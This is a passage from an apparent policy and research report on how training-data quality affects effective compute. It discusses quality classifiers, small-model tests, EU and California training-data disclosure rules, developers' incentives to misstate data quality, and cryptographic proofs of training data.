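where p_ref and p_web are how common such documents are in the reference text and on the web. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web gives s = r/(r + 1) with r = p_ref/p_web, so the order of the documents depends only on this ratio. Suppose that worked physics problems make up 2% of the reference text and 0.1% of the web, while news articles make up 20% and 10%. News is ten times as common in the reference text as physics, but physics problems score 0.95 and news articles 0.67, because their ratios are 20 and 2. A strict filter would keep the physics and drop the news.

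This explains why stricter filtering can raise a model's benchmark accuracy while making it worse at predicting the reference text that the filter is supposed to match. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each (1.7 × 10^19 FLOP), using five reference texts and filters of varying strictness. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But with four of the five reference texts, the loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. Two of these were OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and KnowledgePile, a collection of specialized web text. For both, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

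Nait Saada and colleagues checked the explanation by sorting KnowledgePile, the reference collection, into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The filter had removed the kinds of text that KnowledgePile shares with the ordinary web. They also tried a method that matches the reference text as a whole instead of ranking by the ratio. With OpenOrca as the reference, loss on OpenOrca was lower, but so was benchmark accuracy.

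ARC-Easy was the exception. When the researchers used its own questions as the reference text, stricter filtering lowered the loss on those questions and gave the highest ARC-Easy accuracy. The quality score thus partly measures closeness to a chosen benchmark. No reference text was best on every task, but the combination used for DCLM-Baseline's classifier did fairly well across them, which suggests that the score also partly reflects general quality. The researchers think filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

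Some of the score reflects document length rather than usefulness or closeness to a benchmark. With OpenOrca as the reference, the classifier gave higher scores to short documents, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. The bias disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier on web documents of similar length.

### How far quality classifiers agree

The biases of quality classifiers matter more because different classifiers can select quite different documents. *Nemotron-CC* compares the two best-known ones, from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a single Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% were rated that way by both. The FineWeb-Edu classifier alone selected 35.4%, and the DCLM classifier alone selected 54.4%. The DCLM classifier would therefore reject more than three quarters of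 the documents that the FineWeb-Edu classifier selects.

The two selections still produced similar models. *Nemotron-CC* reports training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each (about 5 × 10^22 FLOP), with most of the text coming from one selection or the other. The FineWeb-Edu selection averaged 59.0% on nine benchmarks and the DCLM selection 58.4%. This order depends on one benchmark, Social IQA, which tests social common sense. Without it, the DCLM selection leads by 61.5% to 60.6%. Very different documents can therefore have about the same training value on average, so disagreement between classifiers doesn't prove that either is wrong. But because classifiers disagree, an outsider can't check one developer's "high-quality share" with another developer's classifier.

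Reflection AI found similar disagreement when it compared both classifiers with its own judgments of quality. It measured how often a classifier scored a good document above a bad one, where 50% is chance. On a small set of documents that the company had picked by hand as difficult cases, the DCLM classifier managed 65% and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 52%. The company's own classifier reached 91%, but its training labels came from a judge model that the company had adjusted to match its idea of quality, so a high figure is unsurprising. (The earlier experiments with human annotators also give little reason to treat such agreement as a measure of training value.)

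Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions of quality. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes three classifiers of educational value, each trained on labels from a different language model (Gemma, Mistral or Llama). The classifiers ranked documents similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87, though the one trained on Gemma's labels gave consistently higher scores than the one trained on Llama's. A standards body could therefore probably get consistent rankings by setting one definition of quality, as long as developers reported percentiles instead of raw scores. Consistent rankings would not show that educational value is the right thing to measure.

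Another option is to report several qualities separately. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores documents for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps only those above the median on all three. Separate scores show more about a corpus than an average would, but anyone who wants to derive a compute multiplier from them still has to decide how much each one matters.

### Training small models as the measure

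A more direct way to measure a corpus is to train standard models on a sample of it and see how well they do. A standards body would fix the architecture, tokenizer, recipe, number of tokens and tests. It would train models of several sizes on a reference corpus to get a scaling curve, then train the same models on the corpus in question. Comparing the results gives a compute multiplier directly, and nobody has to define quality in advance.

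Reflection AI used this measure while developing Beam, with models of roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The company found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and it treats changes below 5% as noise. Replacing the DCLM classifier with the company's own gave a multiplier of 1.35 on general web text, averaged over the model sizes. The two corpora contained the same web pages and differed only in how often the models saw each page.

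The test also takes little compute. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of Beam's pretraining compute. Even a series of progressively larger models would use little of a frontier developer's compute.

However, the multiplier of 1.35 was measured on the company's own validation text, and a different test can reverse the ranking of two corpora. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC than those trained on as much DCLM text, but worse on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The 8-billion-parameter models in *Nemotron-CC* ranked the opposite way on MMLU, with DCLM about 10 points ahead. Li and colleagues found that the method of scoring MMLU can create or remove a gap of this size, so a standard would have to specify the scoring method too. Language also matters. On Chinese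 text, *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) found that the FineWeb-Edu filtering method gave an average of 0.329 on Chinese benchmarks, compared with 0.305 for the DCLM method.

A mixture's score also can't be calculated from the scores of its sources. In *SmolLM2*, a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on MMLU and ARC and matched DCLM on HellaSwag. Averaging the two corpora's separate results would have underestimated the mixture's performance. A developer would therefore need to test every final mixture as well as each source.

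A standard recipe would treat every corpus alike, but it would underestimate a corpus whose value appears only under different settings. DCLM-Baseline's classifier, for example, needed different settings before its value was visible on MMLU.

Scale causes the most trouble, both because rankings can reverse and because small runs repeat less data than large ones. A 20-billion-token sample of a large corpus contains almost no repeated documents, while the full training run may repeat the best ones several times. Beam's training averaged 2.3 passes over its code and 1.5 over its English web text. Reflection AI therefore shrank the available data in proportion to the length of each small run, so that small models repeated each source about as often as Beam would. Without this correction, a small, strictly filtered corpus would look better than it is for a large model.

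The best filter strictness also changed with scale in these tests. The company divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size. Training on only the top three tiers worked best for its smallest models, while training on the top six worked best for its largest test models. For Beam, it kept nine. A standard test that used only the smallest models would have given the highest score to a much more strictly filtered corpus than the one the developer wanted.

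An alternative is to run the test on a larger, partly trained model. For *Nemotron-CC*, NVIDIA divided its web documents into twenty levels by classifier score. It then continued training an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained, using 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from the level under test. Each test took about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Based on the benchmark results, NVIDIA merged the twenty levels into five, one of which combined six levels and held 46% of the tokens. A partly trained model can attempt harder questions than a small new one. But the results depend on what the model has already learned, so everyone would need the same starting model to compare corpora.

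### A measure that uses no benchmark

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a different small-model test that avoids benchmarks altogether. Ordinarily, the best way to predict some kind of text is to train on that same kind of text. If training on corpus X gives a lower loss on corpus Y than training on Y does, then X must be easier to learn from. They call X "better data-conditioned" than Y when

loss on Y after training on X ≤ loss on Y after training on Y

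with the same number of training tokens in both cases. With unlimited data and perfect training this could never happen, so the test measures how efficiently a model learns, which is close to what a compute multiplier is supposed to capture.

The test worked fairly well on artificially damaged text. The researchers shuffled the words in a varying share of the documents. Models trained on less shuffled text generally did better even on more shuffled text, except at the cleanest end. The researchers then fitted scaling curves to models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the largest trained with about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The pattern hardly changed with model size, but it weakened with more training tokens.

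When the researchers sorted real web documents into bands by classifier score, the middle bands did better on the test than both the lowest 30% and the highest 5%, probably because they were more varied. Some pairs of bands couldn't be ranked, because neither gave a lower loss on the other. Such pairs are a basic difficulty for a common scale. With a single number, one corpus must rank above the other or the two must be equal, even when each is better for its own kind of text. The researchers used only the shuffled text to check whether small models predict larger ones, so they haven't yet shown that the measure works at small scale for differences between real corpora.

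### Optimizing for the score

Whatever measure a standards body chose, developers would have a reason to raise their score in the easiest way. They could repeat text if the measure were the formula of Chang and colleagues, or cut documents into shorter pieces if it were a classifier like the one trained on OpenOrca. If the measure used small models and a published list of benchmarks, they could select documents that resemble the benchmark questions, as the researchers did with ARC-Easy. All these changes could raise the score without making a large model more capable at anything else.

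Even without cheating, developers who try many filters and keep the one that scores best tend to choose a corpus whose score overstates its general usefulness. Suppose half the variance in scores between candidate corpora comes from general usefulness and half from closeness to the test, with the two independent and normally distributed. On average, only half of the winning corpus's lead over the typical candidate would then reflect general usefulness. A correction estimated on older corpora, whose makers weren't trying to raise this score, would therefore overstate the new corpus's effective compute.

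A developer that wants to seem less capable could also exploit small-model tests. Mohri and colleagues found that random strings of letters hurt small models but mattered less as models grew. Adding such strings to a corpus could therefore lower the corpus's score on a small-model test by more than it lowers the capability of the final model.

Secret tests that change every year would make both kinds of manipulation harder. But scores from different years would not be on the same scale unless the testers kept samples of the older corpora and trained new models on them each year.

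## What a declaration could say about training data

Developers already publish short descriptions of their training data, because European and Californian law requires it. These descriptions are a natural starting point for data descriptors (short statements about the training data) that could be attached to a declaration of training compute. But lawmakers wrote the requirements for other purposes and left out most of what would help predict a model's capability.

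### The European template

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and older models have until August 2, 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers who don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

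On the form, the developer ticks the kinds of content in the training data (text, images, audio or video) and picks one of three size ranges for each. The developer also gives the languages, the latest collection date and a general description of the content, with source code among the suggested examples. The rest of the form mostly covers where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer reports |
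|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their kind, and the general approach to selecting from them if only part was used |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the kinds of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | Crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (less for small companies) |
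| User data | Which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |

Developers don't have to give the share of each source. A filtered version of a public collection does not count as a new dataset, so a developer who keeps the best 2% of Common Crawl names Common Crawl and indicates its general approach to selecting that part, but doesn't have to give the fraction kept or identify the classifier. The section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, and its instructions exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". This exclusion applies to the classifier that made the biggest difference in DataComp-LM.

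The omissions are deliberate. The European Commission wanted to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights without exposing trade secrets, including how developers curate their data.

### What the size ranges leave open

For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. A model with 8 billion parameters that trained once on each token in that range could have used from 4.8 × 10^19 to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, its loss would be 3.1 at the bottom of the range and 1.96 at the top.

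The top range has no upper limit, so it can only give a maximum for model size. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and more than 10 trillion tokens, and used all of the text at least once, the formula C ≈ 6ND implies fewer than about 170 billion active parameters. The declared range may also understate the number of tokens used in training, because developers report the size of the corpus after processing and before training, which apparently leaves out repetition. A developer who makes four passes over 5 trillion tokens trains on 20 trillion but would tick the middle range.

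The ranges hardly separate current models. OpenAI ticked the top one for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 (*GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*), for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 (*GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*), and again that September for GPT-6 Astra (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are also in the top range, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online collection of developers' answers, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 models are in the middle one.

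### What developers have published

In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the text as a multilingual mixture that includes web content, reference works and source code, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. It identifies the domains it crawled only by category, such as patent repositories and government resources. It lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialized models as sources of synthetic data, and says that experienced professionals created examples of real-world work. It gives no amounts for any of these sources. An outsider can tell that the model learned from newer models' outputs and expert-written text, which suggests a higher multiplier than that of plain web text, but not how much higher.

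The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model, were far more specific. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the size of the text as "17 trillion tokens" and names and links the main corpora. The developers also promised in it to release the code that prepares the data. If the 70-billion-parameter version saw each text token once, its training took about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The summary still doesn't give each source's share of the text, but an outsider could work out the shares from the published data, or train small models on it.

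Microsoft's Phi-4 summary is at the other extreme. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four explicit summaries, plus the Phi-4 document, and none from the largest developers. They graded each against 242 criteria and found that the narrative format made the summaries hard to compare across developers. Publication has since become common. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that continues their work, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but lack one. Apertus 1.5 gets a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. These grades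 measure how well developers filled in the form, so a developer with poor data and complete paperwork would get an A.

### The code of practice and California's law

European regulators can see somewhat more than the public. Developers who sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) keep a Model Documentation Form for each model. The form has boxes for the type of data and for its provenance, with options such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Signatories also describe the main stages of training, and a sample answer on the form includes the number of passes over the data. The AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers to document their curation methods for companies building on their models.

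Signatories record the parameter count on the form to at least two significant figures for the AI Office, while other authorities and customers get only a range. The AI Office must request what it needs, give a legal reason, and keep the answers confidential. The form could therefore help a regulator check a declaration but would not help a rival company or a foreign government.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems available to the public there. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, covering their sources and owners, approximate size, collection dates, copyright status and any modifications. The modifications entry comes closest to describing filtering, but a developer can satisfy a high-level requirement without naming a classifier or what it was trained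 to select. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state attorney general has to enforce it through a general statute on unfair competition.

xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding xAI's claims about trade secrets too general, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). In a defense of the law, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, liken the disclosure to an ingredient label. For predicting capability, the trouble is that the label has neither the amounts nor the preparation.

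### Shares by source

The obvious addition to a declaration of compute is the share of training tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and other sources. The mixture experiments suggest that these shares predict which abilities a model has better than they predict how capable it is overall. The effect is clearest when a source is left out entirely. Aryabumi and colleagues' model trained without code scored zero on writing programs. When a source is included, the effect of its share depends on the benchmark. Changing the shares greatly raised Shukor and colleagues' MMLU score but left their WinoGrande score unchanged.

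The shares need careful definition, because code also appears inside web pages. Suppose a developer has 8 trillion tokens of web pages, 1 trillion of code files and 1 trillion of mathematics. If 5% of the web text is code, the share of code is 10% by source and 14% by content. If the developer then trains twice on the code files and once on everything else, code files make up 18% of the tokens the model sees. The developer could honestly report any of these figures as the share of code, and the conflict between Aryabumi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues shows that the choice can matter. A standard would have to count each token every time the model sees it, and give pages that mix code with other text their own category.

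An auditor with access to the corpus could check the shares with little effort. A random sample of 1,000 passages of equal length would be enough to estimate a 10% share to within about 2 percentage points. An outsider who lacks the corpus but can get the model's token probabilities could compare its loss on code with its loss on prose, since the difference depends largely on the corpus. This could expose a false claim that a model trained on almost no code, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a 10% share from a 14% share, and later fine-tuning may make it less reliable.

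### How the developer filtered the web

A developer could report what fraction of the raw crawl it kept. This gives a rough idea of how much text the developer has and how soon it would have to repeat some. The fraction is a poor guide to the benefit of filtering, because two classifiers that keep the same fraction can have opposite effects.

The fraction also depends on where the developer starts counting. DCLM-Baseline has 1.6% of its pool's tokens, but its classifier kept 10% of the text left after the earlier steps. A developer who started from FineWeb, which was already selected from Common Crawl (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), could report a much larger fraction for equally strict selection.

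The type of filter and its reference text, meaning the examples of good text it learned from, are more informative. In DataComp-LM at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, a filter trained on instruction-style text and Reddit explanations gave a core score 5.3 points higher than one trained on Wikipedia. At the rate DCLM-Baseline's score rises with compute near that scale, matching this gain would take roughly 3.5 times the compute. Both filters could be declared as "fastText classifier, top 10%", so a reader could not see the difference from that entry. Adding "trained on instruction-style text" would let a reader infer the direction of the effect and, if they know the experiments, its approximate size.

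That works only for filters that researchers have tested in public. If a developer uses its own classifier, trained on labels from its own judge model, outsiders can't tell from even an accurate description how much the filter helps. Even developers struggle to tell quickly whether a new filter helps. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, name the lack of an efficient way to verify data quality as one of the two main problems in filtering. An auditor could run the developer's filter on a random sample of Common Crawl to confirm what fraction of pages it keeps and which kinds it tends to keep, but would still have to train models to learn how much the selection helps.

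### Synthetic text

The synthetic share and the name of the generator predict less than one might expect. Niklaus and colleagues got clearly different results by changing only the rewriting instructions while keeping the same generator and synthetic share. Results also differed clearly between two generators of equal size. To be of much use for prediction, a declaration would have to include the style of the text (paraphrases, textbooks or worked problems). The generator's name is still useful because it points to compute that the developer's own training total leaves out.

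Rewritten web pages make the share of synthetic data hard to define. The European template defines synthetic data as another model's outputs used directly for training, and excludes data that a model was used only to "clean or enrich". A faithful paraphrase of a web page arguably fits both descriptions. Two developers with the same corpus might therefore report different shares, such as half and zero.

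The template has a second gap. Developers list synthetic text from public datasets under public datasets, and tick the synthetic box only for text that they or someone acting for them created. A company that downloaded Nemotron-CC, which is about 30% synthetic, and generated no text itself could correctly tick "No".

Checking the share of synthetic text from outside is hard because good paraphrases look like ordinary prose. An auditor with access to the corpus could look for pairs of documents that state the same facts in different words. This would catch paraphrases if the corpus also contained the original pages, but not generated textbooks, which have no source page.

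### The final phase and the cutoff date

Reporting each data source's share averaged over the whole run can hide important text added in mid-training, as with OLMo 2's mathematics. A separate entry for the last phase would help predict abilities that depend on a small amount of specialized text. It is hard to decide where that phase starts, because some developers run two or three such stages, and some put so many questions and answers into the last one that it resembles instruction tuning. A workable rule might be to report the mixture of the last 5% of pretraining tokens, whatever the developer calls them.

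An auditor could measure the effect of this phase by testing copies of the model saved before and after it. The difference would include the effect of the falling learning rate, but an outsider who cares about the final model doesn't need to separate that from the effect of the data.

The cutoff date is the easiest descriptor to check, because anyone with access to the model can test it on dated events. It predicts which recent events the model can answer questions about but is a poor guide to data quality. DCLM-Baseline contains pages only up to 2022, although its developers selected them with methods from 2024. A single cutoff is also ambiguous when different parts of the corpus end at different times. OpenAI reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's data was as recent as August 6, 2026, but that crawling ended around May. The date on which the developer finished preparing the corpus would be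 a better guide to the methods used, but outsiders can't check it by questioning the model.

### Comparison with a public corpus

A developer could instead name the public corpus that its own data most resembles. Outsiders could then look up published results for that corpus or train their own models on it. Otherwise, they often have no information about the data to work from. Penedo and colleagues note that very little is known about how the developers of open models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral created their training data.

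"Nearest" can mean the corpus that shares the most documents or the one that produces models with the most similar performance, and these can be quite different corpora. Every page in FineWeb-Edu is also in FineWeb, but models trained on the two perform differently. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers selected mostly different documents, but the resulting models had similar average scores. The second definition is the useful one here, and a developer can apply it only by training models.

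Once the developer has trained those models, it may as well report the result as a number. A multiplier measured in a standard small run is the only descriptor that a prediction can use without conversion. The developer doesn't have to explain its filters, and an auditor with a sample of the corpus could repeat the test for a tiny fraction of the cost of the full training run. The main drawbacks, as with other small-model tests, are that the result depends on the chosen benchmarks and may not hold at larger scale.

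### Two corpora that look alike on paper

OpenWebText and Ultra-FineWeb are a good test of these descriptors because both consist entirely of web text but differ 12-fold in compute at 10^19 FLOP. The table shows what an honest developer would have to enter for each.

| Descriptor | OpenWebText | Ultra-FineWeb (English) | Does it reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European size range | Middle (9 billion tokens) | Middle (about 1 trillion) | No |
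| Shares by source | All web | All web | No |
| Fraction of crawl kept | Not applicable | About 7% of FineWeb | No |
| Filter and reference text | Reddit links with enough upvotes | Classifier trained on selected examples | Shows a difference, not its size |
| Synthetic share | None declared | None declared | No |
| Cutoff date | By 2019 | Later | Right direction |
| Nearest public corpus | Itself | Itself | Yes, from published results |
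| Multiplier in a small run | 1 | 12 | Yes |

The cutoff date indicates the right direction partly by luck, because the Pile is also newer than OpenWebText and did worse in the same experiment. The filter entry would mislead anyone who assumed that human votes select better text than a simple program does.

Naming the corpus works well here because both corpora are public and researchers have compared them. For private data, the small run is the only option left. It succeeds here partly because the 12-fold gap itself comes from a small run, so the table can't show whether the figure would hold for a large model. Shares by source would do better on a different pair, such as web pages and code, but they fail here because the two corpora differ in which web pages the developers chose.

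### Predicting with a range

Given these limits, an outsider should correct a prediction with a range of multipliers rather than a single value. The range has to cover both measurement uncertainty and the possibility that the multiplier changes between the test's scale and the model's.

Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and the reference corpus is DCLM-Baseline. If the developer adds only that it trained on web text, the multiplier at around 10^21 FLOP could be as low as 1/6, the value for C4. The upper end is a guess, perhaps 3 for excellent private data selection. If the developer also submits to a standard test at 10^21 FLOP and gets a multiplier of 2, with an error of up to a factor of 1.3, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 2.6.

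The next step is to account for extrapolation over the four orders of magnitude in compute from the test to the declared run. If the exponent of the scaling curve is 10% larger or smaller, the multiplier grows or shrinks as C^0.1, a factor of 2.5 over that span. Multiplying each upper end by 2.5 and dividing each lower end by 2.5 gives the ranges below. The losses use Hoffmann and colleagues' constants for the reference curve.

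| What the outsider knows | Multiplier at 10^21 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^25 FLOP | Effective compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.17 to 3 | 0.07 to 7.5 | 7 × 10^23 to 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.80 to 1.93 |
| Web text, tested multiplier of 2 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 0.6 to 6.5 | 6 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.81 to 1.86 |

The test narrows the range of effective compute from about 110-fold to about 11-fold. Nearly all the improvement is at the lower end, because the upper end was already not far above the measured value. The test would therefore help someone who wants a best estimate more than someone who plans for the most capable model consistent with the declaration.

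Most of the remaining width comes from the extrapolation. Without it, the second range would be less than twofold instead of 11-fold. Repeating the test at 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^21 would cut the extrapolation factor from 2.5 to 1.6 and narrow the range to about fourfold. The larger test would use 1% of the declared compute.

These figures assume that the 12-fold gap is as likely to grow as to shrink in larger models, which may overstate the gap for those models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which measured the gap, suggests that better selection may matter less as models grow, because large models can absorb poor text and use up strictly filtered corpora sooner. An outsider who finds this convincing could lower the bottom of the range and leave the top unchanged.

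The outsider should also keep a separate range for each ability. The multiplier could be 2 on general benchmarks and much higher on mathematics, and a single combined range would hide that difference.

### Reasons to understate

Developers have little reason to misdescribe their data's quality on today's forms, because the forms contain hardly any questions about it. That would change if regulators or rivals used the descriptors to calculate effective compute. A developer that wanted to look less capable, or to stay below a regulatory threshold, could then benefit from understating its data's quality.

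A developer could often give a misleading declaration without lying. It could name the type of filter but leave out the reference text, count rewritten pages as cleaned web text, or report the share of its best material as an average over the whole run. An auditor would have trouble calling any of these answers false if the definitions were loose. Precise definitions do more than penalties to prevent such answers.

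Developers also want to keep their methods from competitors. xAI argued in its lawsuit that it had spent heavily on finding high-quality data and that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" (quoted in the National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok*, 2026). The general version of this argument did not convince the judge, and other large developers had already published their disclosures. But the argument would be stronger against a rule that required developers to disclose a classifier's reference text or the data mixture of the last training phase, because these would help a competitor. Companies might be less resistant to disclosing a tested multiplier, which shows how good the data is but not how the developer made it.

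One way to encourage disclosure is to assume a maximum data quality for blank entries. In the example above, a developer that declared only "web text" would be treated as having 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A developer with ordinary data would then want to take the test to lower its figure. Those with slightly better data would follow, to avoid being grouped with the best. The scheme fails for the developers that outsiders most want to know about, those whose data is better than the assumed maximum, because they can get a figure below their true one by not disclosing.

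Some developers have the opposite incentive. A company looking for investors, or a government that wants to deter a rival, may prefer to exaggerate. An auditor therefore has to check for overstatement as well as understatement.

### Proving what a model trained on

All the checks that use the corpus assume that the developer hands over the one it trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to verify this, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a record of the run, containing the training text in order, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier picks a stretch between two saved copies, repeats the training and checks that it ends with nearly the same parameters. Another test takes less compute and relies on models' brief memory of recent text. If the developer used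 certain documents in a stretch, the copy saved at the end of it should predict them better than the copy saved at the start.

Replaying a few stretches is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If a developer gave false data for a share p of the stretches, and replay always exposes a false one, the chance of catching it with n random replays is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a verifier divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 equal stretches and 5% of them contain false data, replaying 60 stretches at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one with false data. This takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the run's compute. If only 1% of the stretches contain false data, the same chance requires about 300 replays, or 3% of the compute. Small amounts of text can matter a great deal in the last phase, so a verifier would do better to replay much of that phase than to rely on random choice.

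Replay has practical problems. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so a repeated run drifts away from the original, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within the tolerance allowed for that drift. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) obtained exact matches across different Nvidia chips by controlling the rounding, but with models no larger than the smallest GPT-2. The verifier also needs the text, the code and the parameters, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

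A developer could in principle avoid handing these over by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces the verifier that a calculation was correct without showing its inputs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train for many steps, so the method is far from practical for them.

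A successful proof would let the verifier compute anything that follows from the record, including the number of tokens, the number of passes, the final-phase mixture and the training compute. With an agreed classifier for types of text, the verifier could also compute each type's share. But the proof would establish only which text the model trained on. It could not show whether a person or a model wrote the text, how much compute a teacher model used to generate it, what fraction of a crawl the developer threw away, or what the multiplier is.

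A proof could, however, make the small-run test much harder to cheat. Before training, the developer would publish a cryptographic hash of its corpus, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. After training, the verifier would choose random documents from the hashed corpus and train the standard small models on them, so the developer could not substitute a worse sample. Replay would confirm that the large model had trained on the same corpus. A developer could still degrade the corpus, for instance by adding random strings that hurt small models more than large ones, but it would then have to use some of its own training compute on them.
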